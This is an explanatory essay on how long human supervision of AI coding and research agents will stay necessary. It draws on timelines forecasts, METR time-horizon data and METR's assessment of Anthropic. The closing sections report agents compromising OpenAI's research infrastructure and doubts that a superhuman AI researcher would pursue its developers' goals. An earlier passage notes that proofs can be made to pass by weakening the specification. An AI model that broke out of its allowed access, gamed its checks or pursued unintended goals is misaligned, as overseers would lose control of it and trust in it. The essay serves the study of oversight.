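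The proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the code. If it assumes the database always returns the current total, but the database sometimes returns an old one, customers can still pay the wrong amount. And some requirements, such as making the checkout page easy to use, are too vague to state exactly.

Proof is therefore most useful for rules that people can state precisely and where mistakes would be serious, such as who can see a patient's records. An agent can help write the specification too, but a person then has to read it especially carefully, because the easiest way to make a proof succeed is to weaken the specification.

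## How long is supervision likely to remain necessary?

Some people who follow AI closely expect it to become able to do without human programmers and researchers in 2027, while others expect this around 2040. Even a correct date wouldn't tell us how long supervision will last, because companies can stop checking agents too early or continue after it is no longer necessary.

### What the forecasts predict

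The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI reaches this milestone when the company developing it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Passing this milestone need not end human programming. Suppose a company's engineers and agents together produce 1,000 units of software a year, while the engineers alone would produce 100 and the agents alone 150. The company has passed the milestone, because it would keep the agents if it had to give up one or the other. But dismissing the engineers would reduce its output by 85%.

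Under the stricter test in *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026), AI research is fully automated if firing a company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. To pass, the agents in the example would have to produce more than 750 units alone. Cotra's much weaker milestone, adequacy, requires only that AI can make some progress without people, however slowly. Cotra warns that for somebody who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the forecast.

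These milestones are forecasts of what AI could do without people, whether or not anybody still checks its work. Forecasting how long supervision will last also requires assumptions about what companies will permit.

### How long does each extra nine take?

Engineers often count reliability in nines: 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had led the AI team behind Tesla's self-driving software, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. Self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations many years before they were reliable enough to sell rides, and Karpathy expected agents to need about a decade. In January 2026 he reported that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his code by hand to leaving most of it to agents, but he still advised watching them closely on any code that matters.

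Gorman makes a similar argument about software in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026). Going from 90% to 99% reliability means removing nine of every ten remaining failures. Gorman, who trains programmers, says that people who have worked on high-integrity software know this is as hard as reaching 90%, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard again. Because errors add up over many steps, Gorman doesn't think that even 99.9% reliability per step would make long unattended runs reliable.

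On Karpathy's premise that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, a laboratory that works at a steady rate will keep adding nines, and each one will cut failures tenfold. The growth of time horizons follows a similar pattern. On Ord's half-life model, doubling an agent's horizon roughly halves its failure rate on short tasks, so one more nine takes about 3.3 doublings. That is 12 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, and 23 months if they double every seven. The premise is therefore compatible with both a short wait and a long one, depending on how quickly the nines arrive. Coding has an advantage over driving here because a laboratory can run an agent thousands of times overnight without endangering anyone.

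Gorman also makes an argument from cost, which is harder to answer. Checks good enough to let an agent run much longer by itself may cost more than the longer run saves, so Gorman expects the cheapest arrangement to keep a person involved. In the break-even example, the programmer's review takes 15 minutes, so automatic checks that replace it would have to cost less than 15 minutes of the programmer's time. Whether they do depends on prices as well as technology. If running a model becomes cheaper and a programmer's time doesn't, the cheapest arrangement will involve less and less of the programmer's time.

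### When might agents finish a week's work 99% of the time?

In November 2026, leading models had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. On the half-life model, the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter, or about 35 minutes, so it has to double about 6.1 times to reach 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 22 months, until September 2028. At seven months per doubling, the pace METR first reported in 2025, it takes 43 months, until June 2030.

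METR's data don't establish that the half-life model is right at such high success rates, so the table also shows the results for the other two curves.

| Curve | 50% horizon divided by 99% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 69 | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |
| METR's curve, as steep as GPT-5's | About 280 | 8.1 | 29 months | 57 months |
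| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | About 1,160 | 10.2 | 37 months | 71 months |

The ratio in the last row is 17 times the ratio in the first, but at the faster pace the difference adds only 15 months. Uncertainty about the curve therefore matters less than uncertainty about the pace.

Supervision would become unnecessary sooner for shorter tasks. In the break-even example, skipping review becomes worthwhile once an agent succeeds on 97% of two-hour tasks. On METR's curve, that requires a 50% horizon of about 142 hours. This is less than two doublings away, so at the faster pace agents would reach it around mid-2027 on tasks like METR's.

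The calculation assumes a steady pace. The 22 months would become 28 if each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, or 17 if each took 10% less time. The difference can be much larger over longer periods. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the parameter that controls whether each doubling is faster than the last could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

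Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of laboratories' computing budgets that they could no longer multiply spending on it quickly. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was still 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

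Another assumption is that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. OpenAI's results on its own staff's tasks give some reason to doubt this. Between March and October 2026, the length of tasks that its agents finished half the time more than doubled, while the length of tasks they finished 80% of the time hardly changed. The 80% values are rough, but if they are approximately right, the agents became able to do longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Supervision would then remain necessary for much longer than the table suggests.

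It also isn't clear that any particular horizon is enough. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project says it is uncertain which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Cotra has suggested that a few weeks might be enough, because people already divide longer projects into pieces about that long. If agents could consistently finish 80-hour tasks, some could plan and hand out the work while others did it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project precisely enough might take two months.

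### Does progress on checkable work carry over to judgment?

METR's trend comes mostly from tasks that a program can score, but a person's judgment is most useful on tasks that a program can't score. Using the trend to predict how long supervision will remain necessary therefore depends above all on whether it also holds for those tasks.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares 50% horizons for different kinds of software work. On tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the horizon seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seemed to be a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks, and that gap did not appear to be growing quickly.

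If the gap stays fixed, it only delays the result. If ordinary work has a horizon three times shorter, the agent needs 1.6 more doublings, which adds about six months at the faster pace. Even the factor of 33 that Naam found for OpenAI's internal work adds only about 18 months. A growing gap could add years. The 6.1 doublings would take 22 months on checkable work if horizons there doubled every 3.6 months, but six years on work that needs judgment if horizons there doubled once a year.

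It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Early in 2026, METR's estimated task length for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14 times the length that OpenAI's agents completed half the time on real work. By the autumn, METR's leading estimate was about 18 times as long as OpenAI's. The rise from 14 to 18 could easily be noise, because the ratios compare different models and METR changed its tasks in between. Both ratios are far larger than Redwood's two or three.

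Evidence is even scarcer for tasks that no program can score. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks but was not surprised that models fell short on them, Newsroom America reports. With so few such tasks and only about a year of results, nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for models' judgment.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman within a few years at engineering for large clusters of graphics chips. That will make experiments much easier to run, but Lambert doesn't think it will make the models dramatically different in nature. As ideas become easier to carry out, good ones become more valuable. On this view, people would hand over most of the coding but still decide what is worth trying.

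### Can an agent learn on the job?

New employees usually need less supervision as they learn how a company works. Dwarkesh Patel has argued since 2025 that language models are much less useful because they lack this kind of learning. He compared improving a model's instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake. The next student gets written notes on what went wrong but no chance to practise.

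If an agent can learn only from notes that people write for it, its fiftieth task will need almost as much checking as its first. Suppose an employee of the online shop lets a customer cancel an order at 3 p.m., after the warehouse has printed its packing lists. After one complaint from the warehouse, the employee will know about the deadline and will probably ask about the warehouse before changing anything else to do with orders. An agent would need somebody to write the rule down, and the note might cover only cancellations.

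Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, Patel still holds that today's models are impaired by their inability to learn on the job, and rejects the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. This is consistent with the earlier piece if automated AI researchers can discover how to make models learn on the job. If that problem proves unusually hard, supervision could last much longer than Patel expects, even if models become very good at the research they can already do.

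### Will somebody always have to decide what to build?

Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986) distinguishes the essential difficulty of software, which is working out what the program should do and how its parts should fit together, from the accidental difficulty of expressing this in code that a machine can run. Removing the accidental difficulty completely could make programmers ten times as productive only if it takes more than nine-tenths of their effort. If it takes half, removing it can at most double their productivity.

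This is a good reason to expect people to remain involved for a long time, and so far they make most of the decisions. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents wrote between January and August 2026. The amount of text is a weak measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a project might take ten words when the project's code took ten thousand. But the result agrees with Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users made most of the planning decisions.

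Brooks, though, was writing about tools that leave the essential work to people. An agent can draft a specification, interview the staff and build three versions for the owner to try. As agents get better at these tasks, they take over some of the work that Brooks thought no tool could remove.

The owner of the shop still has to decide whether express delivery is free at 50 euros, because the answer depends on what the owner wants. But a client who hires a software firm makes the same kind of decision and doesn't usually read the code. Brooks's argument therefore gives reason to think that people will continue to have to set the task and judge whether the result suits them, but less reason to think they will always have to check how the work was done.

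### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Faster progress would shorten every wait in the table above, and there is now evidence of it from inside a leading laboratory. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's employee surveys and its data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

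METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

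The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used this index to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic underestimated its earlier models or because other companies tune theirs more closely to benchmarks.

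Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore check only the weaker part of the case. METR saw the redacted evidence and reached the stronger conclusion, although much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reaches this conclusion from public information in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because laboratories train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. To double the overall pace through better methods alone, researchers would have to improve those methods about two to three times as fast as before.

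Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product:

rate of progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. After some months the easiest improvements have been made, so keeping up the faster pace takes even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speed-up for researchers, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported. METR's 2025 trial showed how unreliable such reports can be. Both steps of the calculation also depend on the assumed formula.

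In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that computing power explains more of the acceleration than METR's result suggests. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but laboratories also use computing power for experiments. Researchers who can run more experiments will find better methods sooner, even if AI does no more of their work. Part of the acceleration would then be weak evidence of AI's ability to do research.

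Anthropic's pace of progress doubled while people were still supervising, and Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. So a large gain from AI doesn't require autonomy, and a company already gaining that much has less reason to take risks for more. But supervision holds up more work as the rest of the process gets faster. If a researcher with agents does ten times as much in an hour, an hour spent waiting for a colleague's approval loses ten times as much work.

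### What the forecasters now expect

Recent forecasts have tended to move towards earlier dates, sometimes within weeks. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, then withdrew the forecast seven weeks later. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so no model had passed 24, but with ten months left the forecast already looked too low. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like METR's. METR's November estimate was about 40 hours, between the two forecasts. METR had moved to more open-ended tasks by then, so the estimate can't test either forecast precisely, but it suggests that forecasters can also overcorrect.

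The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. In its first update of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project tried forecasting from how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was then making coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

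Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, raised the group's expectations again in November. They now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather depend entirely on such AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, including software, before 2028.

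METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these depend on Anthropic's data or its employees' estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

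A forecast that moves so far in three months can easily move again. The forecasters were not the only people surprised. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below half, and warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a long way.

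The sceptics now also expect a shorter wait, or at least give one a real chance. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gives this about a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

| Source or forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Date or chance |
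|---|---|---|---|
| METR | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
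| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

METR's date of 2032 comes from before its assessment of Anthropic, so a new run of the same model might give an earlier one.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what follows once AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to extend AI quickly to other expert work. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a longer wait usually reject this assumption. They think progress will depend on data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR's assessment of Anthropic can't show whether they are right, because an AI company has its own code, plenty of computing power and benchmarks that score each new model. An agent that could automate the company's work might still not be able to find out how a hospital's staff use their booking system.

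The next year should provide some evidence. If models begin to produce research designs that METR's staff use, and if the 80% horizon on real work rises along with the 50% horizon, the case that supervision will soon be unnecessary will be much stronger. If horizons on checkable tasks reach several months while agents still need help with half of the afternoon-long tasks researchers give them, extrapolating from checkable tasks to real work will look like a mistake.

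### Being able to work alone and being allowed to

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to change more slowly than models do. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories and reorganise the work. Likewise, if a hospital needs new procedures, contracts and training before it can release software without a person's signature, it could keep requiring that signature for years after agents stopped needing supervision.

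This argument is weaker for software companies than for hospitals. In the surveys that Wu and colleagues report, the share of developers using agents roughly doubled in less than a year. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold in just over a year. Some organisations are evidently willing to reduce supervision before anyone has established that doing so is safe.

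Somebody also has to answer for failures. If the online shop leaks its customers' addresses, the customers can complain to the shop and a regulator can fine it, but neither can hold the agent accountable. The providers' terms that Farrag and Saber studied leave responsibility with the user, so the shop has reason to want a person who can explain why a change went live.

Even very good human programmers are subject to similar rules. Many companies don't let a senior engineer release a change until a colleague has approved it, and a bank may require one employee to enter a large payment and another to authorise it. These people can do the work alone, but the rules exist because an occasional mistake would be very expensive and because a second person makes fraud harder. An agent that became as reliable as a senior engineer might therefore still need review.

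Someone can be responsible for code without reading every line. A restaurant owner is responsible for food that other people cook, and relies on training, inspections and insurance. If the providers of coding agents agreed to pay for the damage their agents cause, customers would have less reason to check the work themselves, and an insurer could price the risk of skipping that check. A developer who approves a hundred changes a day without comment is hardly supervising them, though the developer may still be formally responsible.

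Better models can create new reasons for supervision. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, so it confined the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to experiments with models of that class fell by 59%.

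OpenAI's target for 2028 is to build a researcher that works "under human supervision". The company says that people currently decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems, and warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

Lifland and colleagues, who expect the earliest dates, assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows development by much, but they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They don't think AI companies are on course to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend. If they are right, agents could become able to work alone at about the time leaving them unsupervised becomes most dangerous.
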